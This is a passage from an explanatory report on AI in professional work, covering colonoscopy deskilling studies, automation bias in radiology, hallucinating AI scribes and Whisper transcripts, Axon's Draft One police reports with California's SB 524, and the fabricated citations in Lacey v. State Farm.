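| After AI arrived, tool on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. They also cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on.

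The table's last row does not fit the simplest version of this explanation. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, and the AI worked as well as it had in earlier trials, they should have found more adenomas with the AI on than they had before it was introduced. They found fewer, although that difference could be due to chance. Something that affected every examination in the second period would explain both this fall and the fall in unaided detection. Deskilling could explain both, but only if the doctors also searched less carefully with the AI on.

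The number of examinations in the study also rose in the second period, from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Patients from a waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas than the earlier patients, and the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. They also lacked data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could have shown whether the doctors were rushing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

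The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre where it had been highest, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% where it had been lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly be regression to the mean, since a more ordinary three months tends to follow an unusually good three. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. That is mildly reassuring, but there were too few to rule out a real decline.

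Researchers could avoid most of these problems with a randomised trial that gives the tool to some doctors but not others, then tests both groups without it. The Polish trial assigned examinations to AI or no AI by date, so it had no comparison group of doctors who hadn't used the tool.

### Norway and Japan

Two other studies did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a pathologist's report.

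| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change in either group from the first phase to the last.

This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it seems. The result for the experienced doctors is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also did not measurably improve while they had the AI. Some may have mostly ignored the boxes, which would have given them little opportunity to become dependent on them. The timing also differed. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided performance, those doctors were still using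 AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after doctors stop using the tool.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a situation closer to the Polish one. A Japanese hospital installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, and doctors worked both with and without it for three years. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the system.

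In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out a different problem in the Japanese data, which is that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the AI's boxes draw attention to trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the hospital's team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, and the team thinks the difference more likely reflects which patients happened to be in each group. That seems right, because a growth of that size is hard to overlook, but only a randomised comparison could settle it.

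### What a hospital gains and loses

The tool usually helps while it is on. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combines 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients, and estimates that ENDO-AID, the system in the Polish study, raises the detection rate by 26% relative to ordinary colonoscopy. Results vary widely between trials. In Denmark, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a rise from 46.6% to 59.1%. A trial of another system, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, found 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a clear gain in only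 one subgroup, and that gain came from very small adenomas.

Finding more adenomas is also only a proxy for preventing cancer. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, doctors using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless, and nobody has followed patients long enough to know whether fewer die.

Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors in the randomised trials had already become dependent on AI. If so, they would have done worse than usual in the comparison group, making the tool seem more useful than it was. A meta-analysis of 20 trials that they cite found a gain of 8.1 percentage points. A hospital would want to know whether that gain is over what its doctors used to achieve or over what they can now achieve without help.

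Suppose deskilling caused the entire Polish fall, so that once a hospital adopts AI, its doctors find adenomas in 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4%. Their overall detection rate after adoption then depends on how well they do with the tool and how often it is available.

| Detection rate with the tool on | Always available | Available 95% of the time | Available half the time |
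| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36.5% (8.1 points above the old rate) | 365 | 358 | 295 |
| 30.5% (8.1 points above the new unaided rate) | 305 | 301 | 264 |
| 25.3% (as in Poland) | 253 | 252 | 239 |

In the first row, the hospital detects more with AI than without it as long as the tool is available for at least 43% of examinations. In the second row, the tool must be available for about three quarters of examinations, and in the third the hospital would have detected more without AI. Occasional breakdowns matter little in any row. If the tool is off for 50 of 1,000 examinations, deskilling leads to only about three fewer detections. The gain from the tool while it is on matters far more, and the Polish study puts that gain in doubt.

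These averages don't show that the three affected patients are all among the 50 who came on a day when the tool was down. Those patients have no way of knowing that their doctor used to be better at finding adenomas without AI. The calculation also assumes that the unaided detection rate stays at 22.4%, but doctors who almost always have AI might lose more skill than the Polish doctors, who worked without it about half the time.

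### When the machine is wrong

Deskilling affects doctors when they work without AI, but they also risk automation bias while using it, which means accepting its suggestions even when their own evidence contradicts them. Automation bias is easier to test in radiologists than in endoscopists, because researchers can show radiologists the same images with and without AI.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced its output. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to rate suspicion of cancer. Radiologists followed the altered advice 36.1% of the time when they saw it before deciding.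 When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct reading to a wrong one in 33.9% of cases.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Some of the scans showed no aneurysm, but the AI had marked one. Both experiments divided the readers by experience:

| | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
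| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mammograms: followed altered advice shown first | 41.7% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Brain scans with a false alarm: rated unremarkable without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| The same scans: rated unremarkable with AI | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

Each group had only two radiologists for the mammograms and three for the brain scans. Pesapane's team also made the AI wrong far more often than a hospital's system would be, so their figures do not measure how often radiologists are misled in practice. With heatmaps, radiologists followed bad advice roughly half as often, 17.8% of the time, but they all saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

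Experience may protect doctors less well when the AI misses something. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment by Taib and colleagues with radiologists who had substantial mammogram experience. Radiologists working alone found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, while those using the AI found 39%. Eye tracking showed that the AI users had searched these images slightly less actively. In colonoscopy, the screen normally shows no AI boxes for most of the examination, so a missing box is even less likely to make a doctor suspicious.

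### Who will check the tool?

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable machine answers can weaken a whole community's knowledge. According to Hila, a person can be justified in a belief either by understanding the reasons for it or by getting it from a source that is usually right. People need both, because nobody can work out everything alone, but on Hila's account only understanding produces knowledge, and relying on sources passes it on. If a machine is reliably right, each person has less reason to do the slower work of understanding. When enough people skip that work, the community produces less of the understanding it needs to judge its sources, and professionals become less able to do their duty in their own field.

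The incentive is similar to the one Hila described for language models, although spotting a polyp is more like recognising a face than following an argument. A doctor who expects the AI to draw a box around a polyp has less reason to search for it. One doctor paying less attention does little harm while colleagues can still spot what the AI misses, but it becomes a problem if they all pay less attention.

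Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, asks whether losing a skill like this would matter. Rosenbluth reports in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that medicine has dropped many skills without harm. Many of today's doctors would struggle to examine a heart without a stethoscope, as their eighteenth-century predecessors did, and no one wants them to practise doing so. In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Davy van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors who spend less effort on spotting polyps may spend more on seeing every part of the bowel and deciding what to do next. They call this "skill reallocation", though the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors did these other things better.

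Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London, answers that AI differs from such tools because it needs people to supervise it for as long as hospitals use it. A model's performance can drift after training as patients and equipment change, whereas a stethoscope works just as well after the hospital buys a new scanner. Doctors can therefore safely abandon the old skill only if someone can tell without it when the AI is failing. A pathologist can identify false alarms, but to find missed adenomas someone has to examine the bowel again or wait years to see which patients develop cancer.

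It is unclear whether AI helps trainee doctors learn to examine the colon themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a randomised trial in which trainees' detection rates were 13 percentage points higher with AI, but in Norway the less experienced doctors kept no clear benefit once the tool was removed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better than those who trained conventionally, but the study followed only six doctors. There is randomised evidence that AI hindered learning in another profession. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, those with the assistant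 averaged 50% and the others 67%.

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of practice with the AI off, and to track performance with and without it separately. Separate tracking costs little, but practice on real patients could lead to more missed detections than it prevents. In the most favourable row of the hospital calculation, and assuming that practice fully restores the old unaided rate, switching off the AI for 100 of every 1,000 examinations would lose about eight detections, while the restored skill would save three when the tool broke down for another 50. On those figures, hospitals should use simulators for practice where they can, and the only justification for practising on patients is to keep some doctors able to train others and check the tool.

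Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, writing about mammography, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases, especially after software updates. This would catch many kinds of drift. For colonoscopy, though, someone first has to find the adenomas in the test videos. If a hospital counts only the adenomas found when doctors examined patients with AI, the test will leave out any that both the doctor and the tool missed, and the tool will score better than it should.

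## Clinical notes and police reports: records written from audio

Doctors and police officers now use AI to turn conversations into official records. A specialist may later rely on such a record to choose a drug, or a prosecutor to decide on a charge. Unless someone keeps a recording, the original conversation can't be re-examined, whereas a second doctor can still look for an adenoma that the first one missed. Doctors call these tools AI scribes. One supplier, Abridge, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens in on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*.

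### From conversation to record

*I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (Gordon, 2026) describes the use of an AI scribe in a family practice in New Jersey. With the patient's permission, Gordon starts an app and puts the phone on the desk. Software transcribes the recording and separates the voices, and a language model turns the transcript into a note in the standard medical format. The doctor then corrects the note and adds it to the patient's record. Police officers who use Draft One, a product from the Taser and body-camera company Axon, follow much the same steps. In both settings, information can go missing or change at each step.

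| Step | What can go missing | What can go wrong in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording | Anything nobody says aloud, such as a rash or a gesture | |
| Transcription | Quiet or overlapping speech | Misheard words, the wrong speaker, sentences nobody said |
| Drafting | Details the model leaves out | Findings or events the model adds |
| Editing and signing | Correct details that the professional deletes | Errors that the professional accepts or introduces |
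| Later use | The recording or first draft, if someone deletes it | A reader takes the model's guess for an observation |

Errors are hard to catch later because each step works from the output of the one before. If a transcript contains an invented sentence, the language model has no recording to check it against and may include the sentence in a fluent note.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

The best-known study of invented transcripts is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which tested Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI released in 2022. The study used research interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with people who do not. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each and ran every clip through Whisper in both April and May 2023.

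The researchers transcribed each clip twice because invented text tends to change between runs, while correct text stays much the same. When one speaker talked about bread and peanut butter, the first transcript added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers picked out clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked them by hand.

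The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The method misses any invented text that was the same in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher. Across the two runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful. In some, Whisper had added violence, turning a story about a boy and an umbrella into one about a killer. In others, it had made up names, relationships or illnesses, or added phrases from online videos, such as "Thank you for watching!" Burke and Schellmann (2024) report in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that one transcript mentioned a drug that does not exist, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

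Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from people without it. The gap did not shrink when the researchers compared people of similar age, education and background. They suspect that Whisper generates text from background noise during pauses. Pauses made up 41% of the average clip from speakers with aphasia and 15% from the other speakers.

Pauses are probably only part of the explanation. In the team's statistical model, the difference in pauses raises the estimated odds of invented text by about 28%. Aphasia raises them by about a further 44% when pauses and word count are equal, although this second increase could be due to chance.

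A doctor cannot see this bias in a single transcript. Most transcripts in both groups contain no invented sentences, and when one does appear, it looks the same whoever the patient is. The bias appears only when someone counts errors separately for each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.7% and 1.2%, an auditor would need about 9,000 clips from each group and a correct transcript of every clip. A company that sells scribes could do this, but a clinic with a few aphasic patients could not. Those patients may also find it harder than most to spot an error in their notes and dispute it.

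OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips that December, only 12 still produced invented text, but nine of those came from speakers with aphasia. The update may therefore have helped speakers with and without aphasia while widening the relative gap between them, though 12 clips are too few to be sure. Products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing comparable on the same clips, but the comparison is biased in their favour because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper failed.

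Later versions of Whisper still produce text that nobody spoke. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which one version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted the model's internal numbers as it ran, which cut the rate on a different set of recordings from 87% to 27%. Developers have also trained other transcription models on Whisper's output (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026), so those models may have learned the same mistakes.

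### Deleting the recording

OpenAI warned against using Whisper in high-risk domains, but companies built medical products on it. Burke and Schellmann reported in 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians had started using Nabla's Whisper-based scribe, which the company estimated had been used for about 7 million visits. Nabla's software erased the original audio, citing "data safety reasons". Doctors who doubted a sentence in a note could check it only against memory, and nobody could measure the scribe's error rate by comparing notes with recordings. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," said William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer. Nabla replied that it was working on the problem and that doctors had to edit and approve every note.

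There are good reasons to delete recordings of medical visits. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a breach at a hospital where an unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Gordon writes that most scribe systems still delete the recording after a set period. If that period is a week, a doctor can check a doubtful passage the next day, but a patient who finds a mistake months later no longer has the recording to prove it. Hospitals could ask some patients for permission to keep their recordings longer. Auditors would then have a sample to check, and hospitals would not have to store every visit.

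### Do scribes save time, and are the notes right?

Scribes save doctors some time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month randomised trial in which 238 doctors used Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe. Nabla cut note-writing time by 9.5% relative to the control group, while DAX made no clear difference. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving in those visits may have been larger. In another randomised trial, with 66 clinicians, documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day and clinicians reported less exhaustion, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* and UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*.

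The largest of these studies was not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes, at five US institutions, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Gordon worries that health systems will press doctors to use the time they save to see more patients, which would leave less time for checking notes.

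Time saved does not show that the notes are accurate, because a doctor saves the most time by signing every draft unread. Doctors in the Nabla and DAX trial said they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 80% of the 141 who used scribes said they spent less time on documentation, and 32% said they saw errors often or always.

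In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration, raters scored notes on five simulated visits without knowing whether a person or an AI scribe had written them. Notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower than notes from 18 clinicians, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The test was demanding. NEJM Clinician reports that two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both people wore masks. The clinicians also probably took more care than doctors do at the end of a long day, and in practice doctors are supposed to correct the scribe's draft.

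That correction works better for hallucinations than for omissions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 generated sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. A doctor reading the note can see an invented drug and question it, but has to remember a symptom to notice that it is missing. Part of the appeal of a scribe is that the doctor no longer has to keep track of such details.

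AI checkers have the same weakness. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. AI models proposed possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, and two other models tried to refute them. About a third of the notes contained at least one proposed error that was not refuted. Excluding invented names and dates, which a real patient record would have supplied, the share was 24.8%. In one consultation a doctor explicitly retracted a treatment, but two of the scribes recorded it as given. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), reports that two scribes also wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had physically examined the patient.

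Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that evaluates AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. But their method seems more likely to miss errors than to exaggerate them. Omissions made up 23% of the errors they found, compared with 54% to 86% in three audits by people. In the companion paper, AI checkers could identify whether a statement in a note had support, but did little better than chance at detecting omissions. A hospital that audits its scribe with another language model would probably have the same problem.

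Official checks have been weak. Before approving 20 AI scribes for health-care providers, Ontario's procurement agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the assessors' comments and found errors by all 20 scribes. Nine had invented information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve had recorded the wrong drug, and 17 had missed details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

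Two recordings are too few to estimate how often these scribes make mistakes in practice. But the test conditions favoured the vendors, who produced the notes on their own premises and could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. They could pass despite mistakes because accuracy counted for 4% of a bid's score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could win approval with zero for accuracy. The agency asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results, so it could not have learned whether a scribe does worse for patients with an accent or a speech impairment.

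Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). But Ontario did not require the software to make doctors confirm that they had read the note, a safeguard the auditor recommended. The auditor also cited Britain as an example to follow, because its National Health Service (NHS) tells hospitals to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that none of the 27 scribes in use there is regulated as a medical device. One scribe recorded "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves, as demyelination, a sign of multiple sclerosis. It is often patients who notice such mistakes. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, began to study scribes because patients had complained of errors in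 their records, according to its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026).

### Police reports from body-camera audio

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains how officers produce a report. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio goes to Axon's online system, which transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft, after entering the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer can also speak or type extra details for the model to include. The draft has bracketed gaps where the audio lacked necessary information. After editing, the officer types their name under a statement that the report matches their recollection and that they are willing to testify to it.

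Draft One does not use the video. It also works only in English. If a witness speaks Spanish, the guide advises the officer to translate aloud, so the draft relies on the officer's version of what the witness said.

Police departments can turn on safeguards against careless signing. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a line about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer has to delete before submitting the report. Another requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Neither shows that the officer compared the draft with what happened, because an officer can skim for the absurd sentences and meet the word requirement by moving words around. Draft One is also off by default for felonies and for incidents with an arrest, which is a stronger safeguard, but a department can switch it on for both.

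In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep its drafts. Officers copied the text into their department's own system, and the original disappeared when they closed the window. An Axon product manager had told police that this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Some departments could not list the reports that involved AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to search for them, whereas the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000 because it required a disclosure at the bottom of each.

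In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that Draft One mirrors the existing process, in which police save only the final, approved report, and that officers remain fully responsible for that report. An Axon director had also compared the drafts to those an officer writes in a word processor. EFF answers that the officer writes everything in a word processor draft, while a Draft One report has two sources. This is convincing, because if one person wrote every draft, discarding the earlier ones leaves no doubt about who wrote the final text.

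EFF describes the research on whether Draft One saves time as mixed, which weakens the case for deletion. Some police agencies found no real time savings. Others praised the tool, though their own data showed that results varied within their departments.

### What a defence lawyer loses

Suppose a police report states that a suspect made a threatening gesture. If the officer wrote that sentence, a defence lawyer can ask where the officer was standing, what the gesture looked like and why nobody mentioned it at the time. If the model wrote it, the gesture may be a guess based on the tone of the conversation, and the officer may have approved the sentence without remembering any gesture. The lawyer needs to know who wrote the sentence, and without the model's first draft, the only evidence is the officer's word.

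In another example from EFF, a suspect says "yeah" while an officer is talking. The suspect may only mean that they are listening, but the model could write that they agreed. Here the lawyer can check what was said by playing the recording, which police normally keep as evidence. Draft One therefore created the opposite problem from Nabla's scribe, whose users had the note but not the audio. However, a lawyer can't use the audio to check what an officer claims to have seen out of the camera's view.

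The lawyer also loses a way to test the officer's honesty. Lawyers look for differences between an officer's report and later testimony, and the officer can now blame the software for any they find. An honest officer may also be blamed for the model's mistake. An officer who reads a fluent but inaccurate draft soon after an incident may come to remember the incident as the draft describes it, and will then repeat the error in testimony. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have told police that they will not accept reports written with AI.

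### California's rules

California became the first state to require police to disclose that they used AI to write a report when its governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and their director, Kate Chatfield, said in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

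| Rule | What it solves | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every page must name the AI program and state that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part" | Lawyers and judges know that AI was involved, and departments can search for such reports | The sentence does not show which part |
| The officer must sign that the facts are true | One person answers for the whole report | An officer can sign without checking |
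| The department must keep the first AI draft as long as the final report | Lawyers can see what the officer changed | A claim in the draft may have come from the officer |
| The department must record who used AI and which footage they used | Lawyers can find the audio and compare it with the report | Audio cannot confirm what nobody said aloud |
| An AI draft does not count as the officer's statement | Officers need not defend errors that they corrected | Lawyers may find it harder to challenge an officer over a suspicious change |

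The exact wording of the disclosure comes from LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025).

Keeping the first draft helps defence lawyers most, but Draft One's design limits how much they can learn from it. The law defines a first draft as one "produced solely by AI", according to the California Legislature's analysis. Draft One's first draft, however, may include details that the officer spoke or typed beforehand. According to Axon's guide, the system logs whether an officer added such details but does not store them. If the first draft describes a threatening gesture that nobody mentions on the recording, the lawyer cannot tell whether the officer supplied it or the model invented it. Axon could fix this by storing the officer's additions alongside the draft.

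Axon announced a setting, scheduled for release in December 2025, that keeps original drafts to help police comply with laws like California's. It is off by default. A second setting deletes the drafts when the storage period for their source recordings ends. A California department that keeps reports longer than recordings would break the law by using that second setting.

SB 524 does not require anyone to count the model's errors. Outsiders can do little to count them themselves because, as EFF notes, California exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure. But departments that follow the law will have the first draft, the signed report and usually the recording. They could compare these for a sample of incidents, count the errors that officers corrected, and check whether more errors remained when the person speaking had an accent or a speech impairment.

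## Public trust: court filings and experiments on disclosure

A judge who reads a police report written with Draft One depends on the software to produce an accurate draft, on the officer to check it, and on the police department to catch officers who don't. Reliance on a tool, trust in the professional who uses it and trust in the institution can differ, though debates about AI and trust often treat them as one thing. A patient may trust a doctor but have little trust in the doctor's software. A lawyer can rely heavily on a research tool while the public, which has never heard of it, still trusts the courts. Error rates help to show whether a tool deserves reliance, and experiments on disclosure show what people think of a professional who admits to using one. There is much less evidence about trust in institutions.

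### Can a source be reliable but untrustworthy?

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that nobody should take a generative model's word for something, even if the model is nearly always right. Trusting a person involves more than relying on them. A client who doesn't trust a careless tax adviser may still rely on the adviser because their boss audits the work. To deserve trust as a source, a person must at least believe what they say. Pritchard holds that generative models fail this condition because they imitate human language without understanding it, and so believe nothing.

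Some researchers dispute that, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it. Pritchard holds that generative models also fail the lower standard of safety, which people apply to objects such as parachutes. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. A parachute that opens 99% of the time, but nearly fails at every jump because of a design flaw, is statistically reliable, yet few people would want to use it.

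Pritchard thinks knowledge requires safety too. Someone who believes their lottery ticket has lost purely because of the odds is almost certainly right, but does not know the ticket has lost, because the belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. Reading the result in a respected newspaper does give them knowledge, because the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers. The error rate alone cannot explain the difference, since the newspaper may well misprint results more often than a ticket wins the jackpot.

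Pritchard cites hallucinations as evidence that generative models are unsafe. A model can invent a source as fluently as it names a real one, and it usually withdraws the invention as soon as a user objects. Pritchard takes this as a sign that the model is indifferent to truth, so that even its correct answers could easily have been wrong. If so, computational reliabilism is wrong to treat a good track record as sufficient grounds for belief.

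The best reply uses another of Pritchard's examples. Skydivers carry a reserve parachute, so a main parachute that could easily fail can still be part of safe equipment. Safety is then a property of the whole arrangement, as Rathkopf says reliability is. A mathematician who believes a theorem because Lean's kernel accepted the proof could not easily be wrong about the proof's validity, even if the model that wrote it often hallucinates. Pritchard accepts much of this, and says people can gain knowledge with generative AI if they combine it with independent support.

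Pritchard seems to generalise too far about users who have only a model's output to go on, because a model can be robust on one kind of question and fragile on another. For example, the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms was robust on ordinary weather but fragile on Hurricane Lee. Pritchard also uses "reliable" in a purely statistical sense, and notes that some philosophers define it more strictly, so that a reliable process would also be safe. A reliabilist could adopt such a definition and ask for a good record under varied conditions. But the user would still need to know which kind of question they were asking, and a lawyer with an unfamiliar citation can find that out only by looking up the citation.

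### Lacey v. State Farm

Jacquelyn Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm over its handling of a claim, and the two sides disagreed about which internal documents the company could keep confidential. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outsider who manages part of a case on the court's behalf. On 14 April 2025 Lacey's lawyers, from the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates, sent Wilner a ten-page brief with 27 legal citations. According to the sanctions order from the Central District of California (2025), about nine of the citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

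The errors came from an outline by Trent Copeland, the most senior lawyer on the team, who was busy preparing for another trial. Copeland had used the legal products CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini. Copeland emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and nobody there asked about it or checked the citations. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, said in a sworn statement that long experience with Copeland had left no reason to doubt the citations. K&L Gates blocked its own lawyers from using such tools until they had been trained, but this did not stop Copeland, who worked at another firm, from sending in AI output.

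Wilner tried to read some of the cases. One decision did not contain the long quotation attributed to it, which strongly supported Lacey's side, and Wilner could not find a case called Booth v. Allstate. Wilner emailed the lawyers. Two hours later they submitted a new version without those two errors but with about half a dozen others, and explained that the two references had been "inadvertently included". Wilner learned about the AI only after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

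In an order of 5 May, Wilner threw out the briefs, refused the request for documents, and told the two firms to pay State Farm $31,100. Of this, $26,100 covered Wilner's fees for dealing with the matter and $5,000 went towards the insurer's legal costs. Wilner did not penalise any lawyer individually, because they had admitted their mistakes and apologised. Lacey, who had done nothing wrong, paid none of the money but lost the chance to see the documents.

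Wilner admitted that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued) by the authorities" cited in the brief and looked them up to learn more. He came close to including the invented material in a judicial order, which would have given it a court's backing.

The case is limited evidence about specialised tools, because Copeland used three and could not say which had produced the errors, or whether some were mistakes in copying notes. It is much better evidence of how trust between professionals can let an error pass from one person to the next. Copeland relied on the tools, the other lawyers trusted Copeland, and Wilner initially gave the brief the trust that judges normally give to large law firms.

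Any of the lawyers could have found the problem in minutes. If one of them had looked up five of the 27 citations at random, the chance of finding at least one of the nine errors would have been about 89%, but the chance of finding one of the two non-existent cases would have been only about 34%. A spot check would very probably have revealed a problem, but it could not have shown that the brief was sound. That would have required checking every citation, which Wilner eventually made them do.

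The lawyers also pointed out that most of the false quotations stated the law more or less correctly. Wilner called this a weak excuse. Judges need citations so that they don't have to take a lawyer's word for the law, and a false citation defeats that purpose even when the lawyer is right.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

Companies that sell legal research tools have advertised them as a solution to invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The model can then work from the text of a decision instead of its training data.

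In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested this kind of claim between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected just over 200 questions, registered them publicly before the test, and had people with legal training grade every answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. This definition is broader than Rathkopf's because it includes errors from any cause.

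| Tool, as tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
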